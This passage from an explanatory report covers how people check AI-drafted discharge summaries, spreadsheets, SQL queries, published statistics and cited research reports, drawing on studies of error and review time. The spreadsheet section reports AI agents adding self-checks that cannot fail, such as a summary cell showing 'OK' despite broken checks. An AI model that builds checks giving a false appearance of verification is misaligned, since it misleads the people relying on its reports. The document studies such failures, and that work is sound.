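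That comparison favours the checker, since a majority verdict varies less than one colleague's opinion. If every disagreement was two against one, each clinician matched the majority on about 92 percent of sentences and 94 percent of claims. By this estimate, the checker was about as good as a clinician on sentences and worse on claims. The estimate slightly overstates the clinicians' agreement with the majority, because each clinician's own vote helped decide it. High scores are also easy to reach when most statements are correct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the 30 claims in the summary above, and if that is typical, a program that accepted everything would score about 90 percent.

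VeriFact doesn't check for omissions, and it assumes the record is correct. It could accept warfarin at 5 mg based on three notes, and it could not detect the omitted penicillin rash.

### Blinded comparisons of discharge summaries

In several studies, doctors rated AI and human discharge summaries without knowing which was which. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that overall quality did not differ significantly. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

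*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found much the same at a Dutch hospital, with 292 pairs of summaries and eight reviewers. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete, and the total scores were equal. However, 43 of the AI summaries did not have the full trust of both their reviewers, compared with 13 of the physicians', and nine of those 43 were rejected outright. AI summaries can therefore match physicians' summaries on average score and still include more that a doctor would not want to rely on.

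Doctors in the third comparison edited the summaries before anyone rated them, which is closer to how hospitals use AI drafts. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), trainee doctors in New York had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the physicians' text. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions in 200 ratings.

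Unlike in the other two studies, the edited AI summaries were more complete, probably in part because they were longer. But when the raters compared the summaries for false statements, they preferred the physicians' version 52 times and the AI version 19 times, and saw no difference 129 times. In 43 of the 52 cases, they rated the physicians' version only slightly better.

Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* calls this concern automation bias, the tendency to trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes. The study can't confirm that explanation because nobody rated the summaries before editing, so the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. They came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had to work from summaries of summaries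 and often got the order of events wrong. The raters also gave identical ratings only 26 to 47 percent of the time, depending on the question.

### How long review takes

Trials of AI scribes usually measure documentation time, which combines reviewing and correcting the draft with any other writing. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026), Tan, Rafi and colleagues had observers time 169 consultations by nine experienced users of the scribe in Singapore. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per patient without the scribe and 4.5 with it. Total time per patient hardly changed, at 13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it.

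O'Kane and colleagues found few direct measurements of editing in their review of 57 studies. In simulations, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. That time includes waiting for the draft, copying it into the record and all other computer use, so reviewing and editing must have taken less. Together they took at most about 0.85 times as long as writing a note by hand. The checking ratio is lower still because it excludes corrections.

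Larger studies also find modest savings. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Documentation time fell by about a tenth, or 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, but work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Most adopters had chosen to use the scribe, so the result may not apply to their colleagues.

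Randomised trials avoid that problem. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual method. According to a summary by Rotenstein and colleagues, only one scribe did better than the usual method, with a saving of 9.5 percent. In another randomised trial, documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day without loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

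The evidence on discharge summaries is thinner. *MedAgentBrief* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in 2025, in which 11 physicians received AI drafts by email and used 57 percent of them. Of the seven physicians with earlier times for comparison, five became faster, by at most 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by at most 1.5 minutes. Yet TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that more than 65 percent of the physicians thought they had saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. Editing a draft may feel quicker because it is less tiring, and burnout scores did fall during the pilot. Hospitals therefore shouldn't rely on users' estimates to judge whether AI saves time.

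### Whether a quick review is enough

Review may be quick because a doctor who has just finished a consultation can notice a wrong medicine or a missing symptom without looking anything up. In feedback on 100 drafts, the Stanford physicians reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, but judged 88 harmless even without editing. TechTarget quotes the researchers as saying that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that the omissions did not alter immediate decisions.

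Review may also be quick because it misses errors. The Stanford physicians could report only the problems they noticed. The trainees in New York had three minutes for a whole summary, about the time the clinicians in the VeriFact study needed for a single statement. O'Kane and colleagues note that omissions are particularly hard to spot. They also found that quality scores did not consistently reflect clinical safety.

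Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, classes medicine as a field where checking remains intact because the risk to patients makes it worthwhile. Cao's evidence is that clinicians still review AI drafts. But in the New York study, one of those Cao cites, the AI summaries still contained more false statements after doctors had reviewed them.

Clinicians can check visit notes from memory more reliably than discharge summaries. The clinician who reviews a visit note took part in the whole conversation, often minutes earlier. Hospital patients pass between shifts and wards, so the doctor who signs the discharge summary may have first met the patient that morning. A doctor in that position has to read much more of the record to do the same check.

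Links to the source notes help here too, and the New York hospital has since added them to its drafts. In a pilot with heart failure patients, physicians who relied on linked summaries often reviewed the record faster with no loss of accuracy, according to *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. Links can't help with facts that nobody recorded, so the easiest way to check for something like the penicillin rash is to ask the patient or her daughter about allergies before discharge.

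## Checking spreadsheets, data analysis and statistical results

A medical record is mostly free text, so a person has to read it. Spreadsheets and databases are mostly numbers, and a computer can repeat a calculation on them in seconds. Data analysis is still harder to check than it looks, because the checker learns very little from repeating the calculation.

Suppose an online shop asks an AI system whether free delivery makes customers spend more. The system writes a program, runs it on the shop's orders and reports that the average order was $150 with free delivery and $75 without. Before acting on this, the shop needs answers to three questions:

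1. Did the program do the calculation that the report describes?
2. Did it handle the data correctly, for example by counting every order once?
3. Is comparing averages the right way to find out what the shop wants to know?

Rerunning the program shows only whether the same code and data give the same result. It is worth doing because it can reveal a figure in the AI system's report that no calculation produced. But it won't reveal a mistake in the code, such as counting some orders twice, because the program repeats the mistake on every run.

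The following checks cover all three questions, roughly in order of effort:

1. Inspect the inputs for duplicates, blanks, mixed units and hidden rows.
2. Count the rows before and after each operation.
3. Reconcile the totals, which means comparing them with figures that should be equal, such as those in the shop's accounts.
4. Recompute a few figures by hand or by another route.
5. Read the formulas or code for wrong ranges and typed-in numbers.
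6. Find out which data the analysis left out and how it treated missing values.
7. Ask whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusion follows from the result.

The last two need someone who knows the subject. If two customers rate a product 5 and 4 and a third leaves the rating blank, the average is 4.5 when the program ignores the blank and 3 when it treats the blank as zero. Both averages are easy to calculate, but only someone who knows why the rating is blank can say which is right.

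### Counting rows and reconciling totals

Double counting often happens when a program combines two tables, an operation called a join. Suppose the shop's order table has three rows, for orders of $100, $200 and $300, which total $600. The last order went out in two parcels, so the shipment table has four rows. An AI system joins the tables to add delivery dates and gets this:

| Order | Amount | Shipment |
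|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 1 |
| B | $200 | 2 |
| C | $300 | 3 |
| C | $300 | 4 |

It then adds up the amounts and reports sales of $900. The code runs without an error message, and every row in the joined table is accurate. Counting rows reveals the mistake in seconds, because the join turned three rows into four.

A row count can also match by coincidence. If order A has not shipped yet, an ordinary join drops it. The joined table then contains B once and C twice, so it has three rows, the same number as the order table. But its total is $800, and comparing that with the original $600 reveals the problem. Counting the distinct order numbers also reveals it, because there are now two instead of three.

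A spreadsheet's total can be right even when the figures behind it are wrong. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, gives the example of a cost of $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. An agent that divides the yearly cost evenly by 12 gets $3,041.67 a month, but the right figures are $3,100 for January and $2,800 for February. The monthly figures still add up to the right yearly total, although every one of them is wrong. Someone who plans to use the monthly figures therefore has to reconcile at least one month.

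Typed-in numbers are harder to see, because a cell shows the same value whether it contains a formula or a number. One way to find them is to change an input and watch the result. If doubling the price of a product leaves its revenue unchanged, a cell between the two probably contains a typed-in number. Finding a wrong range, such as a sum that stops at row 12 when the data continue to row 13, usually requires reading the formula.

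### How many spreadsheet errors people find

Reading formulas is slow, and people miss many errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that inspectors found 60 percent of the errors on average in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. Panko also cites a study in which experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than others but found no more errors.

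Some spreadsheet errors are much harder to spot than others. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports an earlier test in which 65 people inspected the same spreadsheet. Fifty-seven percent noticed a sum that included extra cells. Only 15 percent noticed a number stored as text, which Excel leaves out of a sum, and 6 percent noticed an error involving a lookup formula.

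Omissions can be especially hard to find. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes an experiment in which inspectors detected omissions much less often than other errors. If a budget has no line for insurance, no cell looks wrong. But 58 percent of the people in the earlier test noticed a formula that left out a variable, perhaps because they had a formula to examine.

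Several inspectors find more errors than one. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) puts the detection rate at 50 to 60 percent for individuals and up to 80 percent for teams. If three inspectors each found 55 percent of the errors independently, together they would find about 91 percent. The 80 percent figure is lower, which suggests that inspectors tend to miss the same errors.

The errors that remain matter because a result often depends on a long chain of cells. In the laboratory studies that Panko collected, people made errors in 3.9 percent of cells. If an inspection removes 60 percent of these errors, the same calculation as for other long chains of steps puts the chance that a total depending on 100 cells is still wrong at

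$$1-(1-0.039\times 0.4)^{100}\approx 0.79.$$

Without the inspection it would be 98 percent. This is again pessimistic, since some errors don't affect the total. But inspections of 85 real spreadsheets, which took several days each, found errors in 94 percent of them.

Thorough inspection of a spreadsheet takes many hours. From experience with commercial inspections, Aurigemma and Panko put the average at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours in total. They also cite audits at PricewaterhouseCoopers that took 25 to 75 hours for spreadsheets of moderate size.

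Software that flags suspicious cells is much quicker than human inspection, but its usefulness depends on the kind of errors present. Aurigemma and Panko tested two such tools on spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Human inspectors found 54 of them. Five people then ran both tools and judged whether each flag would have helped. This gave 970 chances to catch an error, and the tools succeeded five times.

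The tools did badly because most of the errors were planning errors, where the student had the wrong idea before typing anything. For example, a student may believe that an annual interest rate applies every month. The resulting formula is tidy and matches the formulas around it, so a tool has nothing to flag. People found 48 percent of the planning errors and 69 percent of the slips in carrying out a correct plan.

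A study of 50 business spreadsheets found nearly the opposite, with software detecting about four-fifths of the errors that inspectors reported. But the inspectors spent only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and did not talk to its author, so they may have missed many planning errors. The software's share of all errors, including those the inspectors missed, is therefore unknown.

### Errors in spreadsheets that AI agents build

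Planning errors are also the main problem in spreadsheets made by current AI agents. Poeltl and colleagues gave more than 20 agents a set of 101 tasks, such as valuing a company or scheduling the repayment of its debts. The hardest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. On tasks of at least medium difficulty, the most accurate agent got every answer right 59 percent of the time.

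The researchers went through every attempt with a wrong answer and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Faulty construction | 11% | Modelling 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
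| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers using a product grow past 100 percent |

Misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85 percent of the Claude and GPT agents' faulty attempts. Blank cells and error messages are easy to notice, but a formula that wrongly doubles everyone's salary can be consistent in every row. The checker therefore has to compare the spreadsheet with the instructions as well as check its arithmetic.

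One task required agents to model a company's finances for each of 3,653 days and answer 130 questions. Only one agent answered all of them correctly. On one question, seven agents gave the balance of shareholders' capital ($933.6 million) instead of the cash movement ($26.4 million). Recalculating the balance would have confirmed their figure, so a checker would have found the mistake only by rereading the question.

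Agents often add their own checks to a spreadsheet, but these may prove very little. In one attempt, an agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In another, a summary cell showed "OK" unless a check showed "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a broken check returned an error code. Poeltl and colleagues found this fault in dozens of workbooks. A quick test is to put an obvious error into a copy of the spreadsheet and see whether the summary cell changes.

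The layout also affects how long a check takes. On harder tasks, agents often wrote long, nested formulas, which make errors difficult to locate. The best agent passed only 16 percent of the tasks when the requirements included clarity and reuse as well as correct answers. An unclear spreadsheet can be costly even when its numbers are right. Poeltl and colleagues mention one that led Barclays to buy 179 more assets from Lehman Brothers than it intended in 2008.

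Human experts make fewer mechanical mistakes, but their judgement is not a perfect reference either. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts' financial models were well organised and had correctly linked formulas, but their forecasts were sometimes too simple, for example using a short historical average despite a visible trend. Actual task times also differed from the estimates by about 30 percent, so a checking ratio based on estimates such as the 33 hours above could be off by a similar amount.

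### Answers that leave out part of a workbook

Many people use AI to answer questions about existing spreadsheets. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested this with 70 requests that professionals had written about workbooks and data files. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3 percent of its attempts, and the median across 20 model configurations was 19.3 percent. The professionals based their requests on work where AI models had failed them, so the failure rate on ordinary requests is probably lower.

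In all four failures that Garre and colleagues examined, the answer left out information. One request was for a table of rental agreements that had either a discount about to end or a date on which the tenant could leave early. The model correctly listed six of the nine agreements. The other three were on another tab, and a filter hid one of them.

To find such omissions, the checker has to search the workbook for every entry that meets the conditions. A good first step is to use a short program to list all tabs, hidden rows, filters, comments and pasted images. The checker should also open the original file, because programs that load a workbook as plain tables keep the values but drop comments, colours and drawings. In one task, the answer appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet.

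Checking a claim that something is missing takes the same search. When asked which of two products was ready for sale, a model recommended both and wrote that the workbook did not list who was handling a pending certification. That information was in another tab, which also showed that only one product was cleared.

### Checking database queries

Larger collections of data usually sit in a database, which people query in a language called SQL. AI systems can translate a question into an SQL query that runs in a fraction of a second. But a wrong query also runs and usually returns a believable answer.

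The best measurements of human time come from Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. They gave 12 questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten wrote their own queries, and the other ten used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o that wrote queries they could read, edit and run.

| | With the AI tool | Writing SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
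| Correct answers | 46% | 64% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.08), and one participant whose tool kept timing out accounts for part of it. Without that person, the figures are 50 and 64 percent. The model is also old, and each question came with hints about which columns to use, so the results may not apply to current tools or vaguer questions.

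Of the 65 wrong answers from the group with the AI tool, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and other authors with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21. The error isn't visible in the number 39, but a list of the matching names would have exposed it almost immediately. Looking at a few of the rows behind a count is one of the quickest ways to check a query.

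Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud. The confidence these participants expressed in positive remarks did not reliably predict whether the answer was correct.

Better explanations of the query may help. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a study of 30 people that tested SQLucid, a tool that links a plain-language explanation to the query and lets users edit it. Accuracy reached 85 percent with SQLucid, compared with 56 and 67 percent with two other tools. But in a separate study, three interfaces for correcting AI-written queries gave no significant gain over editing the SQL directly.

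The reference answers used to test these systems contain many errors, as the SWE-bench tests did. Ipeirotis and Zheng took their questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. They audited the 12 reference queries in their study and found that one answered a different question and another conflicted with its hint. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited a larger part of BIRD and a second benchmark, and found errors throughout both.

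*MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day manual check of one BIRD test set. Annotators worked individually, reviewed each other's work, and then did a final inspection. They corrected 412 entries. The most common fault in the queries was logic that did not match the question, a fault that running the query cannot reveal.

### Whether checking takes as long as writing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei says that "some data processing programs" take as long to check as to write, because the checker has to follow someone else's code.

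In the database study, people with the AI tool took two-thirds as long per question as those without it, including the time spent asking the question, waiting and making corrections. Checking alone must have taken less. But more than half of their answers were wrong, so their checking often missed errors. Per correct answer, the AI group spent 912 seconds and the other group 992, a ratio of 0.92. That is close to what Wei describes, but it is not a checking ratio, because it covers the whole job and includes time spent on wrong answers.

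An older study gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to check short analysis programs. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals check analyses written by ChatGPT's Code Interpreter. The professionals completed 52 checks in sessions that each set aside about 40 minutes for this work, or roughly 17 minutes per check, including the time to understand the question and the data. Someone who knew the data might well write such an analysis in that time, but the study did not measure this, and thinking aloud probably slowed the participants down.

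The study is more informative about how people check. In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts first focused on the AI system's procedure. Once they suspected a problem, they often turned to the data. One analyst noticed that a search for Nivea products had missed the brand "Nivea Men", then filtered the original table to make sure. Another found that the number of rows in a combined table didn't match a quick mental estimate. Others checked whether percentages added up to 100 or compared results with what they already knew, such as that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film.

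Reading the procedure first can persuade the reader that a wrong step is reasonable if the explanation is clear. One analyst used the AI system's explanation and code to predict the result, then approved the result because it matched. But the system had counted returned units when the question was about the number of different products. Of the 52 analyses, 39 contained errors, and in at least five of those the analysts noticed no problem. As with summaries, it is safer to form an expectation from the original material before reading the procedure.

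Some checks take far less time than Wei's example suggests. A reviewer can count rows and reconcile totals without following the code. Checking can also be quick when the output and the reference fit in one picture. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) timed people as they checked and corrected numbers that an AI model had read from a chart, using a tool that drew the extracted points on top of the original. A chart with six points took 31 seconds and one with 15 took 33 seconds, and calibration took up most of that time.

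At the other extreme, a large spreadsheet can take at least as long to check as to build. To test one properly, the checker needs to know the correct results for a set of inputs. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the only way to get these for a complex spreadsheet may be to build a second one. The checking ratio is then about 1 before the checker has compared the results. If they differ, someone has to find out which version is wrong. Even matching results may be wrong, because both builders may have misread the instructions in the same way.

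Wei's remark therefore fairly describes a thorough check of a short program or a complex spreadsheet, but not the quick checks, which catch some of the worst errors in a few minutes.

### Consistency checks on published statistics

Readers often have only the published results, without the data or code. They can still detect some errors because statistical results depend on each other. Many papers report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that usually reflects the sample size) and a $p$-value. The $p$-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below .05 counts as statistically significant. Readers can calculate the $p$-value from the other two numbers.

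Suppose a report gives "$t$(28) = 1.85, $p$ = .04". In a two-sided test, a $t$ statistic of 1.85 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a $p$-value of about .075, which is not significant by the usual standard. Before calling this an error, the checker has to find out whether the test was one-sided, meaning it checked for an effect in only one direction. A one-sided test would halve the $p$-value to about .04 and make the report correct.

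A program called statcheck does this calculation automatically. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on more than 250,000 $p$-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the papers that reported these tests contained at least one $p$-value that did not match the other numbers reported for the test. One paper in eight had a mismatch large enough that it may have changed the conclusion.

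As with hallucinations in summaries, the rate per item looks much lower. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* reports that the same research found any mismatch in 9.7 percent of $p$-values and a mismatch that changed the conclusion in 1.4 percent. The serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant. This could mean that authors are less likely to recheck a result they hoped for, but it could also reflect deliberate misreporting.

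Other samples give different rates. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found at least one mismatch in 63 percent of articles and a serious one in 20.5 percent. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one mismatch in 39 percent.

In the philosophy study, Statcheck could not read any results in 46 of 220 papers, because the authors had reported them incompletely or in another format. A paper with no flags may therefore be one that the program could not check.

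A flag can also point to a harmless slip. One article reported a chi-squared statistic of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and $p$ = .002, but the program calculated $p$ = 1. With one degree of freedom, the same statistic gives .002. The 120 may be the number of participants, written in the wrong place, in which case the article's conclusion stands.

The check takes seconds and works equally well on results in an AI-written report, but it tests only whether the published numbers are arithmetically consistent. If the shop's program had counted some orders twice and then calculated a $p$-value from the inflated data, the numbers would still be consistent.

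### When careful analysts disagree

The shop's report on free delivery can pass every check so far and still support the wrong decision. Suppose these are the eight orders behind it:

| | Orders | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery | $40, $50, $60, $450 | $150 | $55 |
| Paid delivery | $60, $70, $80, $90 | $75 | $75 |

Customers with free delivery spent twice as much by the mean, but less by the median, or middle value. If the analyst excludes the $450 order as unusual, the mean for free delivery falls to $50. Each figure is correct, and an analyst could defend any of them. The mean is more relevant if the shop cares about total revenue, and the median if it wants to know what a typical customer spends. With only eight orders, none of these figures is strong evidence that free delivery affected spending.

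Real analyses involve dozens of such choices. In the best-known study of their effect, 29 teams used the same data on football players to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams disagreed about the size of the effect and whether it was statistically significant, as *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) recounts. In another study, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about social policy and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. In a third, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on the same data, and their results varied from team to team by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

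A margin of error usually covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. In the finance study, a reader who relied on that margin would have missed another source of uncertainty about as large. Repeating the calculation with the same choices wouldn't reveal it either.

Such studies used to take months or years to organise, but AI agents make it much easier to repeat an analysis in different ways. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave agents the same data and hypothesis but varied the model and the wording of the instructions. One dataset was used to test whether watching television news predicts a mismatch in people's political views. The agents chose different control variables, statistical methods and ways of combining years, and produced a range of defensible analyses of the same question.

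If ten such analyses give similar answers, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the choices in which they differ, but it may still depend on a choice that all ten share. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, in which 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about a stock market fund, warns that agreement among AI analysts could hide this problem. Many questions have no single best method, and training may lead models to all use the same one.

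If the analyses disagree, the checker can find out which choices change the answer and ask someone who knows the subject whether there is a good reason for each. In the shop's case, the checker would look at the $450 order. If it came from a business that bought supplies for its whole office, it is weak evidence about other customers, and the shop may want to analyse business orders separately.

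## Checking literature reviews and research reports claim by claim

One analysis rarely settles a question, so people also rely on reports that combine many studies. AI research agents can write these reports by searching the web for minutes or hours, then producing several pages with citations. Checking a report takes more work than checking a summary of one document, because each claim may have a different source. The checker also can't tell from the cited sources which other studies exist.

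### One cited sentence

Suppose a school district asks an AI agent whether its high schools should start later, and the report contains this sentence:

> Starting school later improves teenagers' grades (Moreno and Hale, 2019).

The study is fictional. The checker has five questions to answer about it:

| Question | What the checker does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Searches for the title in a scholarly database | Lookup |
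| Is it the work described? | Compares the authors, year and journal with the database record | Lookup |
| Does it contain the claim? | Finds the passage in the full text | Careful reading |
| Do the strength, population and conditions match? | Compares the claim with the methods and results | Reading, with some training in research methods |
| Is it the right source to rely on? | Looks for a retraction, the original study and better evidence | A lookup for retractions, otherwise a subject expert |

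The first two take about a minute when the reference is correct. Here the database lists a paper with the right title, authors and year. Searching the paper for "grades" finds the claim, in the introduction, that later start times improve grades. But the citation for that claim is a 2014 trial, so Moreno and Hale are repeating someone else's result, and the checker has to read on to find their own.

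The study followed 300 students aged 16 to 18 at one school, which moved its first lesson from 8:00 to 8:50. Grades in morning classes rose slightly, and afternoon grades stayed the same. The school also reduced its class sizes that year, so the later start may not have caused the improvement. The report generalized from a small change among older students at one school to teenagers as a whole. A subject expert might also know of a trial that assigned dozens of schools to different start times, which would be much better evidence.

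Paywalls mainly affect the third and fourth questions. Abstracts are usually free, and this one might say only that grades rose after the change. A checker who can't open the full text would probably accept the claim, because the class sizes and the afternoon grades appear only there. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested AI search tools and research agents in *DeepTRACE* and could not read roughly 15 percent of the web pages the tools cited, because the pages were paywalled or unavailable.

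### References that do not exist

Confirming that a source exists is the easiest of these checks, but many authors evidently skip it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on virtual environments. The journal it cites is real, as are the volume and page numbers, but the article doesn't exist. Others have plausible author names and technical titles, so a reader has to look them up to discover that they are fake.

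Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. As with legal citations, a failed lookup did not prove fabrication. A search of two large scholarly databases matched 95.1 percent of the titles, leaving more than five million references unmatched. The researchers then removed items that weren't academic works, corrected titles their software had misread, and searched again, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

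Some of the remaining references were genuine works missing from the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before AI chatbots became common, rather than classifying individual references as fabricated. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91 percent in SSRN, a collection of working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections they studied.

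A stricter count is much smaller. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that many in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Their estimate would also count references whose titles became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons, while a count of identified cases misses fabrications that nobody could confirm. Both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

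Specialists in language technology make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three of the field's conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

Publication is poor evidence that anyone has checked the references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained after peer review and editing. Fabricated references were spread thinly over many papers, so a few correct entries are weak evidence that the rest of the list is correct.

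Automatic tools shorten the search, but people still have to do much of the work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and confirmed 30 as fabricated, about one in 15. It counted only clear cases, so some of the other 434 may also be fabricated. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 citations for manual checking in submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026. Checking them all would take 750 hours at an illustrative five minutes each.

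### How often the source supports the claim

A reference can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven AI models on 800 medical questions and used a program called SourceCheckup to compare 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one.

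As in summaries, the errors seem concentrated in some of the answers. The program itself uses an AI model to judge whether a source supports a claim. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the program's judgments agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88 percent of the time.

More recent models still have this problem. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports. Their program then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the results for six of the models.

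| Model | Link works | Right subject | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore accept most citations, including many that don't support the claim. When Onweller and colleagues allowed longer research by raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to pages on the right subject about as often as before.

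The scoring was strict, so the last column may understate how well the citations support the text. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program assumed it applied to every uncited sentence before it, though it may have applied only to the last one. The AI judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with web search. It also cites a test based on questions from users of the search tool Perplexity, in which the best agent scored 65 percent for citation quality. The tests use different questions and different rules for what counts as support, so none of these percentages reliably predicts how a new report would score.

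DeepTRACE, which tested systems in August 2025, distinguishes statements that cite the wrong source when another listed source supports them from statements that no listed source supports. Among five research agents, the share of citations that supported their statements was highest for GPT-5, at 79 percent, and lowest for Gemini, at 40 or 50 percent (the paper gives both figures). The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5 percent for GPT-5 to 97.5 percent for Perplexity. If a statement cites the wrong source, the checker can look for the right one on the list, but if no listed source supports it, the checker has to search elsewhere.

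Even the best agent's reports were a lot of work to check. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or about 200 citations, and roughly 40 of those did not support their statements. At three minutes per citation, checking all 200 to find those 40 would take ten hours.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used an AI judge because their study needed about 80,000 comparisons. Human checking would have cost $100,000, at three minutes per comparison and the $25 an hour they paid annotators. On 100 comparisons that people also did, the judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at only 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

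These tests also leave out the last question about the fictional school study, whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. A statement that correctly repeats an unreliable blog post could pass all three tests in the table above.

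### How often people misquote their sources

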